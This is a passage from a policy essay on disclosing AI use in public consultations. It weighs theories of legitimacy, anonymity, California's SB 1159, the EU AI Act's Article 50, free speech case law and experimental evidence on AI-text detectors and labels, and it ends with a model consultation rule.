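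Fisher also gives an epistemic reason for origin labels. People make false statements because they are mistaken, dishonest or careless with the truth, and listeners have learned to look for their motives. Language models make different errors, such as inventing references, so readers need to know a text's origin to choose the right checks. This reason still applies when a person adopts the text as their own, since a resident may sincerely believe that a planning policy exists when a chatbot made it up. But an "AI helped" label covers both corrected spelling and an invented court case. Asking "Where did you get this?" is more useful because it can expose errors by both people and software.

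Another argument against labels is that they would make readers' judgement worse. *Automated Propaganda* (2025) opposes laws that require labels on AI-generated political content, arguing that people reason very poorly about such information and that the threat of coordinated disinformation seems overstated. The argument concerns social media, and an officer may reason more carefully than someone scrolling through posts. Still, a council can find out how many residents rely on the same AI system without labelling any letter. After residents submit their letters, it can ask an optional question about which system they used, and withhold the answers from officers until they have finished reading.

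### The proceduralist account: sponsors, spending and one voice each

1. Decisions are legitimate when the procedure treats people as equals.
2. For Kolodny, this requires equal opportunities for influence. For Christiano, people must also be able to see that they are being treated as equals.
3. Money allows one person to speak through many others. Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, warns that algorithmic communication can threaten political equality because only some people have the means to use it.
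4. So officials should give each person one hearing, and anyone who pays for other people's messages should disclose that and how much they spent.

The last step is an inference, but Kunst and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about campaign platforms. They want US law to treat these platforms as political action committees (organisations that raise and spend money on politics). If the label left out the amount spent, a residents' association that spends £60 on leaflets would get the same label as a developer that spends £40,000 on a consultant. A council could require figures only above a threshold, such as £500, so that neighbours do not have to keep accounts.

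Kunst and colleagues also consider the defence that coordinated posting works like a trade union, giving ordinary people influence they lack individually. They accept this only if four conditions hold. Groups without money must have the same access to the tools, participants must be able to see who is behind an instruction and who funds it, they must be able to change the text substantially, and the platform's operator must be identifiable. In their view, commercial platforms fail all four. The second condition concerns participants, whom disclosure proposals often leave out. It implies that the developer's consultant should tell residents who is paying before asking them to sign, as well as telling the council afterwards.

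Origin labels, by contrast, would require Ana to label her letter but not a resident who had a solicitor's help. If officials discount labelled letters, Ana has a smaller say because she needed help. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives this worry some support, though it covers messages to citizens, not from them. Openly using AI for political outreach in the US and UK made people trust the organisation behind it less and see the outreach as less legitimate. Kunst and colleagues make a related objection that requiring proof of human authorship, for example by monitoring how people type, would disadvantage non-native speakers and create a two-tier public sphere.

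A council could remove the inequality by making residents disclose human help as well. But then almost every good letter would carry a label, and officials would learn very little from them.

This objection does not protect officials, who have no claim to an equal hearing from the public they govern. Suvanto and colleagues note that UK government guidance already recommends that staff signpost AI-generated content, although politicians rarely disclose their own use. Labels on official text are easy to add and do not harm equality, but they must not replace an official's name. Residents who receive a refusal marked "produced with AI" still need someone to question. Stanford HAI's *The Promise and Perils of AI-Mediated Political Communication* (2023), which summarises Sarah Kreps's experiments on legislators' messages, similarly pairs disclosure with human accountability.

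### Views about representation: proof and scope of the mandate

1. A message on behalf of other people represents them in the sense of acting for them only if they authorised it.
2. Readers cannot tell this from the message. Ludwig holds that a spokesperson's words commit the principal only if the audience knows that the spokesperson has permission.
3. So whoever speaks for others must say who authorised them, what the permission covers and how people can withdraw it. This is an inference from Ludwig's condition and from the idea that representatives must be accountable.

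The writer of a letter "on behalf of the residents of Mill Lane" might have to add that 14 of 60 households voted for it at a meeting in May. An AI delegate might write, "Ana asked me to oppose anything that makes the walk to school more dangerous. She has not read this message." The council officer then knows that Ana cares about the walk but may have no opinion on the drainage plan, which the delegate also criticises. The council should record that criticism as a suggestion from the software until Ana confirms it.

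Nobody can supply a mandate for simulated residents. If the council uses them to look for arguments, it should publish the results as a simulation and not count them as responses.

### Anonymous political speech

Most of these rules make somebody identifiable, and some people have good reasons to stay hidden. *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation* collects arguments for and against anonymity. In the eighteenth century, the publisher Christoph Martin Wieland defended it as a form of equality, since an unknown person with something clever to say has as much right to be heard as the head of an academy. The economist Timur Kuran warns of people publicly agreeing with whatever seems to be the general opinion. Minority views may then die out because nobody hears the arguments for them, or stay hidden until they suddenly surface. If everyone on Mill Lane seems to oppose the homes, a resident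 who wants them may not dare to say so under her own name.

On the other side, John Stuart Mill opposed secret ballots because voters hold a share of public power and should be ready to justify how they use it. The political theorist Danielle Allen values anonymous speech but recognises that it makes deception easier, because listeners can't judge the speaker's interests. For example, a developer's consultant could exploit a consultation that accepted any number of unsigned letters.

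The essay distinguishes three features that people conflate when they call speech "anonymous". Traceability is whether anyone can link the words to a real person. Connectedness is whether the words reach people in the rest of the speaker's life, such as an employer or neighbour. Durability is whether the speaker keeps one name long enough for others to challenge what they said. A durable pseudonym, such as "Publius", is enough for people to hold a speaker to account within a discussion.

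The deliberative account does not require real names from residents. The independent team that checks senders could issue codes that also open a message box, and then destroy its list. The officer could leave a question in the box, and the sender could answer it anonymously. This protects people only if the council's software does not record where they logged in from. The code does not help an officer judge testimony she cannot check. She can visit a gate, but she may reasonably give less weight to an unnamed sender's account of a near miss.

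In the essay's account, people who have to justify their use of power should face a stronger kind of accountability, tied to a real person. Councillors and officers therefore could not sign decisions with pseudonyms. By inference, the same would apply to sponsors, who use money to gain influence through other people. A tenants' group that spends more than £500 should name itself and a contact, but not members who fear their landlord. Mill's argument fits all these people better than it fits a resident who writes a letter asking to be heard and decides nothing.

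### What each speaker owes

| Account | Citizens | Lobbyists and campaign organisers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | Confirm that they have read and mean the text, or say that nobody has. Answer questions, under a pseudonym if necessary | Name the client and someone who can explain every clause | Name someone who can explain each reason. Label messages that nobody approved |
| Epistemic | Say what they saw and where their other facts came from | Disclose templates, talking points and the number of people approached | Publish their sources and how they summarised comments |
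| Proceduralist | Show that they are one real person, with no origin label | Tell officials and supporters who is paying, and report spending | Publish how they chose what to read |
| Views about representation | Show a mandate if they or their AI delegate speak for others | Show that the client authorised them and that each named supporter agreed | Show their legal authority, and never present a simulation as public opinion |

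### A model rule for a consultation

A council could print the following on its form for Mill Lane.

1. **One response each.** Use your own name, or a code from our independent checking team. We will check facts in unsigned responses but will not count them as people.
2. **Your agreement.** Confirm that you have read your response and that it says what you think. If software sent it and you have not read it, say so, and we will ask you to confirm it. If someone used your name without permission, tell us at any time and we will remove the response.
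3. **Your sources.** Tell us what you have seen yourself, and where you got any other facts.
4. **Organised responses.** If you organise or pay for other people's responses, tell us and them who is paying. Send us any wording you supplied and the number of people you approached. If you spend more than £500, tell us how much.
5. **Speaking for others.** Say who authorised you, what they authorised and how they can withdraw.
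6. **Our reasons.** We will name an officer who can explain each reason for the decision. We will publish how we chose and summarised responses, including any use of AI.
7. **Help from AI.** You may use AI to write your response. Unless clause 2 applies, you do not have to tell us.

| Clause | Deliberative | Epistemic | Proceduralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One response each | Supports, since copies add no reasons | Supports, if officers still check unsigned facts | Strongest support |
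| 2. Your agreement | Strongest support | Matters mainly for personal testimony | Supports removing forged names, but does not need proof of reading |
| 3. Your sources | Supports | Strongest support | Accepts, if a response without sources still counts |
| 4. Organised responses | Supports, so that people can question the sponsor | Strongest support for disclosing wording and numbers | Strongest support for disclosing sponsors and spending |
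| 5. Speaking for others | Supports | Supports, as it shows how many people a claim comes from | Supports, as it prevents double counting |
| 6. Our reasons | Strongest support | Supports publishing the method, but needs the officer's name less | Supports |
| 7. Help from AI | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | Strongest support |

Views about representation give clause 5 its main support, and also require the ban on forged names in clause 2.

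The accounts dispute only clause 7. Monti would want Ana to disclose the chatbot's part in her letter, and Fisher's argument about distinctive errors gives officers some reason to want to know. The optional question about AI systems would show the council how widely residents rely on them. It would not satisfy Monti, because neighbours who read the published letters would still not know which ones AI had worded. But they could ask Ana a question through the council, and she could tell them about the gate.

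## Test the rule against existing law and the evidence on labels

Clause 7 of the form lets Ana send her letter without saying that a chatbot worded it. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have recently written rules on similar matters. Neither set binds an English council, but both show what happens to a rule like the one for Mill Lane when lawyers draft it and opponents attack it. Experiments on detectors and labels help show which parts of such a rule anyone could enforce.

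### California's SB 1159

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. State senator Christopher Cabaldon wrote it partly in response to the emails about gas heaters. The roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) were 38–0 in the Senate and 74–0 in the Assembly. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, changes seven laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast. It should take effect on 1 January 2027.

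The legislature found that these laws presuppose participants with "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community", and that AI systems lack all of these. Companies are not conscious either, yet they count as "persons" under several of the same laws, and the legislature covers them by including "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation". A company fits that description because people run it and answer for it, much as Hobbes's bridge can have a representative because its governors appoint one. So answerability seems to matter more here than consciousness, which clerks cannot test for.

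In each of the seven laws, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms now exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots. An agency can therefore disregard a comment that software sends on nobody's behalf. In its June analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the exclusion would change much, because no agency had treated AI as a person.

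People may still use AI, including autonomous agents, to take part themselves, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The permission doesn't require anyone to read what the software sends. A letter at level 5, which Ana's tool sends without her seeing it, would apparently be lawful, although the legislature objects in its findings to submissions that lack genuine human deliberation. The findings point towards the adoption reading of the title question, while the rules require little more than answerability.

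The legislature did not define an ordinary volume. Ana's single letter is clearly safe, and her fifty versions probably are not. A neighbour who drafts forty letters with a chatbot might be at risk, though a retired solicitor who writes forty by hand is not.

The law also bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. The ban covers invented people as well as stolen names, and it applies to government agencies generally. Its weakness is that it covers only AI. A consultant who puts one handwritten template under 1,000 names from a marketing list does the same harm without breaking this section, though other laws on fraud or impersonation may apply. CiviClick denies using AI in the gas heater campaign. If that is true, the ban would not have covered the campaign even if every signature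 had been false. The section sets no penalty of its own, and the word "knowingly" would make it hard to use against a client who ignores warning signs, as the broadband companies did in 2017.

SB 1159 does not require anyone to disclose AI use or name a sponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) analysed an earlier version in March that would also have amended the Political Reform Act, which governs lobbying and campaign finance in California, but only to exclude AI from that act's definition of a person. The final law does not amend the act. A developer could secretly pay to recruit 1,000 willing supporters without violating SB 1159.

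### Who decides that a comment came from a machine?

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy objected that officials would have to decide which comments came from humans without clear criteria, and could not do so accurately without invading people's privacy. California's open meetings law for local government lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare somebody an AI and then ignore their records request or leave their comment out of the record. It also worried about reporters and researchers who use AI to send the same request to many agencies, which is useful work that involves more requests than any ordinary resident would send. Both groups thought agencies already had adequate ways to handle excessive requests.

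The committee answered part of this by adding the permission for people to use AI themselves, but it did not answer the main objection. The final law gives officials no test for deciding whether a person stands behind a comment, and no procedure for people they mistake for bots.

The law lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool", but these tools don't have to check text. A companion law signed the same day, SB 1000, requires AI companies to provide them. According to its text, as published by CalMatters (2026), a company's tool must let people check whether an image, video or audio recording came from that company's own system. The tool might expose a fake face at an online hearing, which Cabaldon also worried about, but it would not help with 20,000 emails. A clerk who wants to screen letters would have to use an ordinary text detector, which makes errors.

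### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates how AI is labelled, not whether it may take part in public discourse. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that provide chatbots must design them to tell people they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

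People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics and public administration. They need no label if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In guidelines adopted on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) set fairly strict conditions for this exception. A reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or approving a text after a quick look is not enough. The public must be able to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. If AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer signs off, the exception no longer applies.

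This is close to the last step of the deliberative argument, that a text somebody has adopted needs no origin label. The Commission is stricter about facts than that argument is, and its standard suits a newspaper or a ministry better than a resident. It is less strict about who answers for the text, because a company can hold editorial responsibility while someone else does the review. A reader who finds a contact address may therefore still not reach anyone who can explain the reasons behind the text.

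Under this rule, a planning officer who struck out every reason she could not defend would not have to label the Mill Lane notice. She would have to label it if she then had a chatbot rewrite the approved notice and posted the result unread. A ministry publishing a speech like Karsten Wildberger's could also omit the label if its staff had checked the substance. The exception applies whatever the speech's topic, so a minister could lawfully warn children about chatbots without disclosing that a chatbot wrote the warning.

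The duty does not cover most of what a council receives. Ana's letter is exempt because she uses AI in a personal capacity. A consultant is paid and so does not qualify for that exemption, but the Commission does not regard private correspondence as published, even when it is professional. So a consultant who sends a European regulator 1,000 AI-worded emails about a regulation would probably not have to label any of them, while a small website that posts unreviewed AI-written articles about the same regulation would have to label each one.

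The guidelines are more helpful on AI delegates. According to *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, an agent that acts autonomously must disclose whom it is acting for, and do so again at key steps such as authorisation. This duty resembles clause 5 of the Mill Lane form, but it covers only real-time or nearly real-time exchanges with people, so a delegate that emails a single letter may fall outside it.

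A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, has required paid political advertisements since October 2025 to name their sponsor and give access to details such as the amount spent. It covers attempts to influence laws and regulations as well as elections. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which suggests that a heavy disclosure duty can remove speech. That is another reason for the Mill Lane form to ask for spending figures only above £500.

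### Bots and political advertisements

California's bot law, in force since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. It doesn't cover a planning consultation, which involves neither a sale nor an election. It might apply to the campaign bots that text voters, if the campaign hides that they are bots. But the law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it is doubtful that it covers private text messages. Operators can also avoid liability by disclosing that they are using a bot.

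More than twenty US states now regulate AI in election material, mainly realistic images, audio and video. Florida, for example, requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use generative AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the purpose is to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Such rules cover videos like Ken Paxton's of his opponent dancing, but not private text conversations in which software words a candidate's positions.

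California passed three laws on election material in 2024. One requires clear disclosures on AI-altered campaign ads, one restricted deceptive election content, and one required large platforms to remove or label that content. Courts have blocked the last two. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the social media company X argued that one of California's laws on AI-generated content violated free speech, and that in 2025 a federal court struck down significant parts of that law because federal law took precedence.

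The table applies the three main laws to cases from earlier sections, as if each had happened where the law applies.

| Case | SB 1159 | Bot law | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's AI-worded letter | Allowed at an ordinary volume | Does not apply | No label needed |
| AI-worded emails to a regulator in stolen names | **Banned** if the sender knew | Does not apply | Probably no label needed |
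| Willing supporters, hidden sponsor | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Campaign bot that texts voters | Does not apply | Possibly banned if it hides what it is | The bot must disclose that it is AI |
| Official notice that AI drafted | Does not apply | Does not apply | Label needed unless a person reviewed it and someone is responsible for it |

None of the three deals with hidden sponsors, although they were one of the two most harmful features of the broadband and gas heater campaigns.

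### How far free speech law limits a rule

An American council that adopted the Mill Lane form would have to respect the First Amendment, which protects anonymous political speech. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on unsigned campaign literature by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that Ohio could punish fraud, but the ban also covered leaflets that were not false or misleading. A duty on every resident to label AI text has the same fault, because it burdens honest residents like Ana in order to catch forgers.

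The Court has been more willing to let governments check identities and track money. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), people who had signed a Washington State referendum petition wanted to keep their names from the public. The Court held that states may generally disclose such names, partly because this helps detect fraud, but that signers who can show a real risk of threats or harassment might win an exemption. The ruling supports clause 1 well, since that clause asks respondents for a name but lets them use a code instead.

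The most useful precedent for clause 4, on organised responses, is *United States v. Harriss* (1954). The Court upheld a law that made lobbyists disclose who paid them, and read it as covering direct pressure on Congress, including pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". The consultant's emails fit this phrase well, whether or not AI worded them.

Mandatory labels on political speech raise another problem, because they force people to say something. In 2024, a federal judge blocked California's ban on deceptive election content and objected to the label it required even on satire. At the required size, the label would have filled the screen of a parody video and obscured the joke. A short tick-box on a consultation form is a much lighter burden, but a court would still ask what it achieves. The evidence below suggests that an origin label on residents' letters achieves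 little.

Lawyers also disagree about whether AI output is protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally is, because restricting it would restrict the people who use AI to speak and those who want to read the results. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates through a model's particular outputs, since the model has no rights and its developers do not know what it will write. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were speech, though the case, which concerned a teenager's death, was still at an early stage.

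This dispute matters for a chatbot's conversation with its user, but much less once somebody sends the text to a council as their own. Ana speaks when she sends her letter, as McIntyre did when she handed out leaflets she had written on her computer. Salib's argument does not apply to a message that a person has read and chosen, though it could apply to level 5, where no person knows what the software wrote. The adoption test therefore has some legal use, even though SB 1159 does not include it.

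British councils work under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also protects political speech but allows proportionate restrictions. They probably have more freedom to require labels than American councils, but they too would need to show that the labels do some good.

### Can people recognise AI text?

A rule that depends on readers spotting AI text will usually fail. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles. Participants were right about half the time, partly because they took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Such readers would think a person wrote Ana's sentence about walking her daughter to school, even if AI wrote it.

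Practice can make people much better at spotting AI text. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer had five people who often use chatbots for writing each judge 300 articles, and the group's majority verdict was wrong about only one. A council could put five such people on its planning team, but they might do less well with letters, which are shorter than articles and many of which mix a resident's words with a chatbot's. The model rule also doesn't require anyone to determine whether AI wrote a letter.

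Detection software has improved as well. Early detectors were unfair to people writing in a second language. Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). The detectors classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly, but on average they wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. They relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged as AI-written.

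Current commercial detectors do much better. University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best detector they tested, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind, even on passages under 50 words. But even a detector this good causes problems when officials use it to judge individual letters.

### Two hundred false accusations

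Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, and people wrote every one of them without AI. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags

20,000 × 0.01 = 200

of them. If the agency discards flagged comments, 200 people lose their hearing because of how they write. At the 2.4% rate at which the classifier of British parliamentary statements flagged texts from before ChatGPT, the figure would be 480. A detector that errs only once in 1,000 comments would still flag 20 people.

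How far an official can trust a flag depends on how many of the comments are AI-worded. The next table uses the same 20,000 comments and 1% rate, and assumes the detector catches 90% of AI-worded comments.

| Share of comments that AI worded | AI-worded comments flagged | Human-written comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| 2% | 360 | 196 | 35% |
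| 10% | 1,800 | 180 | 9% |
| 50% | 9,000 | 100 | 1% |

In a consultation like the one at the US communications regulator, where AI text was very rare, more than a third of the flags could be wrong. An official who does not know the true share of AI text cannot tell which row of the table applies to her consultation.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Say that 2,000 of the 20,000 people write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. That makes 110 false flags in the first group and 90 in the second. The overall rate is still 1%, but second-language writers, a tenth of the total, receive more than half of the false flags. Before buying a detector, a council should ask for its error rates on second-language writers and on short letters, as well as its average.

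People whose letters are wrongly flagged as AI-written can do little about it, since few can prove that they typed their own letters. Even a correct flag does not show whether the sender read the letter or whether the name on it is real.

### Do labels change minds?

Labels did not make AI-written messages less persuasive in a study of 1,601 Americans, though supporters of labels often expect them to (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

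The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, with a margin of error of under two points. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Disbelief doesn't explain these results, since 94.6% of readers shown the AI label accepted it. Without a label, only 31% realised that AI had written the message. Older people were somewhat less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written.

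Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm views on, used polished arguments based on evidence, and described the AI as an expert. A label might matter more on a message that sounds personal, such as a parent's account of a near miss, because readers have more reason to care whether a parent wrote it.

Labeling a chatbot as AI also did not measurably reduce its influence in conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in 2026, reports an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among those who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw an AI notice with the EU's label for AI-generated content. The experiment ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points, and 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it afterwards. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade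 them did reduce its influence.

Readers seem to discount a message when they learn that its source wants something from them, but hardly at all when they learn that software produced it. This suggests that sponsor disclosure, such as "the developer paid for this email", would help an officer more than origin disclosure, such as "AI helped to write this email". The experiment did not test sponsors' names, so this inference needs its own test.

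Even an explicit label may not do much to reduce a chatbot's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared a basic AI notice with two explicit warnings that the chatbot tended to flatter its users. The basic notice had no effect. The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice.

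### Do labels cost speakers trust?

Labels affect what readers think of the speaker. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A council therefore cannot prevent this loss of trust simply by making the label mandatory for everyone.

News readers react similarly. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. The researchers thought readers took the label to mean that AI had done everything unsupervised. Ana would have the same problem, because an officer may read "AI helped to write this", which is true of her letter, as "nobody checked this".

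Together, these results weaken the case for origin labels on residents' letters. The label barely protects an official from a persuasive but weak argument, and it makes the person who honestly discloses look worse. Someone who leaves it off avoids that harm unless a detector catches them, so a labelling rule would mostly penalise honest people. Hardly any of these experiments involved officials reading real letters, so the size of the penalty at a planning office is unknown.

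Loss of trust is a weaker objection to requiring disclosure from officials. *Unspectacular Feed* also reports on news articles that carried detailed notes about AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers checked the sources more, but they trusted the articles less and subscribed less, which is a commercial problem for a newspaper. If residents check a council's notice more carefully because they know that AI drafted it, they are more likely to find the measurement from the wrong side of the bend. The decision may then be more legitimate even if residents are less willing to accept it.

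Labels may also be worth having even if they change no one's mind. Monti wanted disclosure because people taking part in a debate are entitled to know whom they are dealing with, and findings about persuasion don't refute that. Evidence that labels don't change minds does remove one common argument for making them compulsory, that they protect readers from being misled.

### Do people avoid AI-run deliberation?

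The Mill Lane council would have to publish any use of AI to summarise responses, and this might discourage some residents from responding. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch studied a related reaction in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), the experiment that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes. They asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about taking part in deliberation, telling some that AI would do tasks such as moderating and others that humans would do them. Those told about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion.

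Because the reluctance varied with how people saw AI's benefits and risks, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" based on people's attitudes to AI instead of their education or income. On the proceduralist account, this divide would be a real harm. If a council moved its consultation on an AI company's data centre to an AI-run platform, the residents most worried about AI might stay away.

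But people in this study were judging a description. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* likewise measured how people in the US and UK judged the idea of political messages from AI, rather than messages they had received. People who tried such systems judged them more favorably. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants whose AI agents spoke for them were only somewhat less satisfied than those who spoke in person. These participants had agreed to take part, though, and people who refuse never have the experience that might change their minds. A council can limit the divide by offering a route without AI, such as a meeting with an officer, and telling residents about that option when it announces the platform.

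### Which disclosures can a council enforce?

| Disclosure | How officials can check it | What still depends on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, for residents and lobbyists | No reliable check on a single text | Nearly everything |
| Origin, for officials | Drafts, software logs and contracts | Use of private accounts |
| Sponsor | Contracts, invoices and payment records | Payments that nobody has reason to look for |
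| Confirmation | Single-use codes, or contact with a random sample | Whether the person read the text |
| A named person who answers | Look for the name and ask a question | Little, since a poor answer is itself informative |

The requirements for confirmation and a named person are the easiest to enforce. An officer can see whether a brief has a name on it and return it if it doesn't. She can also find out whether 1,000 supporters agreed to their emails by contacting 100 of them and following up with those who don't reply. She doesn't need to know what software anyone used for either check. She still has to rely on real supporters' honesty about whether they read the email before agreeing, but she can ask them what they meant.

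Sponsor disclosure can be enforced, but slowly and usually by a body other than the council. Payments leave records, but a council rarely has the power to demand them. New York's attorney general found out who was behind the fake broadband comments four years after the agency received them, long after the vote. Councils therefore need a remedy that works before the decision. If an organiser will not show who paid and how supporters agreed, the officer can still consider the campaign's arguments but refuse to report its number of supporters to councillors.

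The model rule is right not to require origin disclosure from residents, because it depends almost entirely on their honesty, and enforcing it with a detector would create the 200 false accusations. Requiring it from officials makes sense, because a council controls its own software and can keep the drafts, and an auditor can later compare them with what the council published.

The form for Mill Lane needs two changes. Clause 4, on organised responses, should gain the sentence: "Keep a record of how each person agreed to respond, and show it to us if we ask. If you do not, we will consider your arguments but will not report how many people support them." The form also needs a new clause:

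8. **Detection software.** We will not reject your response, or give it less weight, because software suggests that AI wrote it. If we are unsure what you mean, we will ask you.
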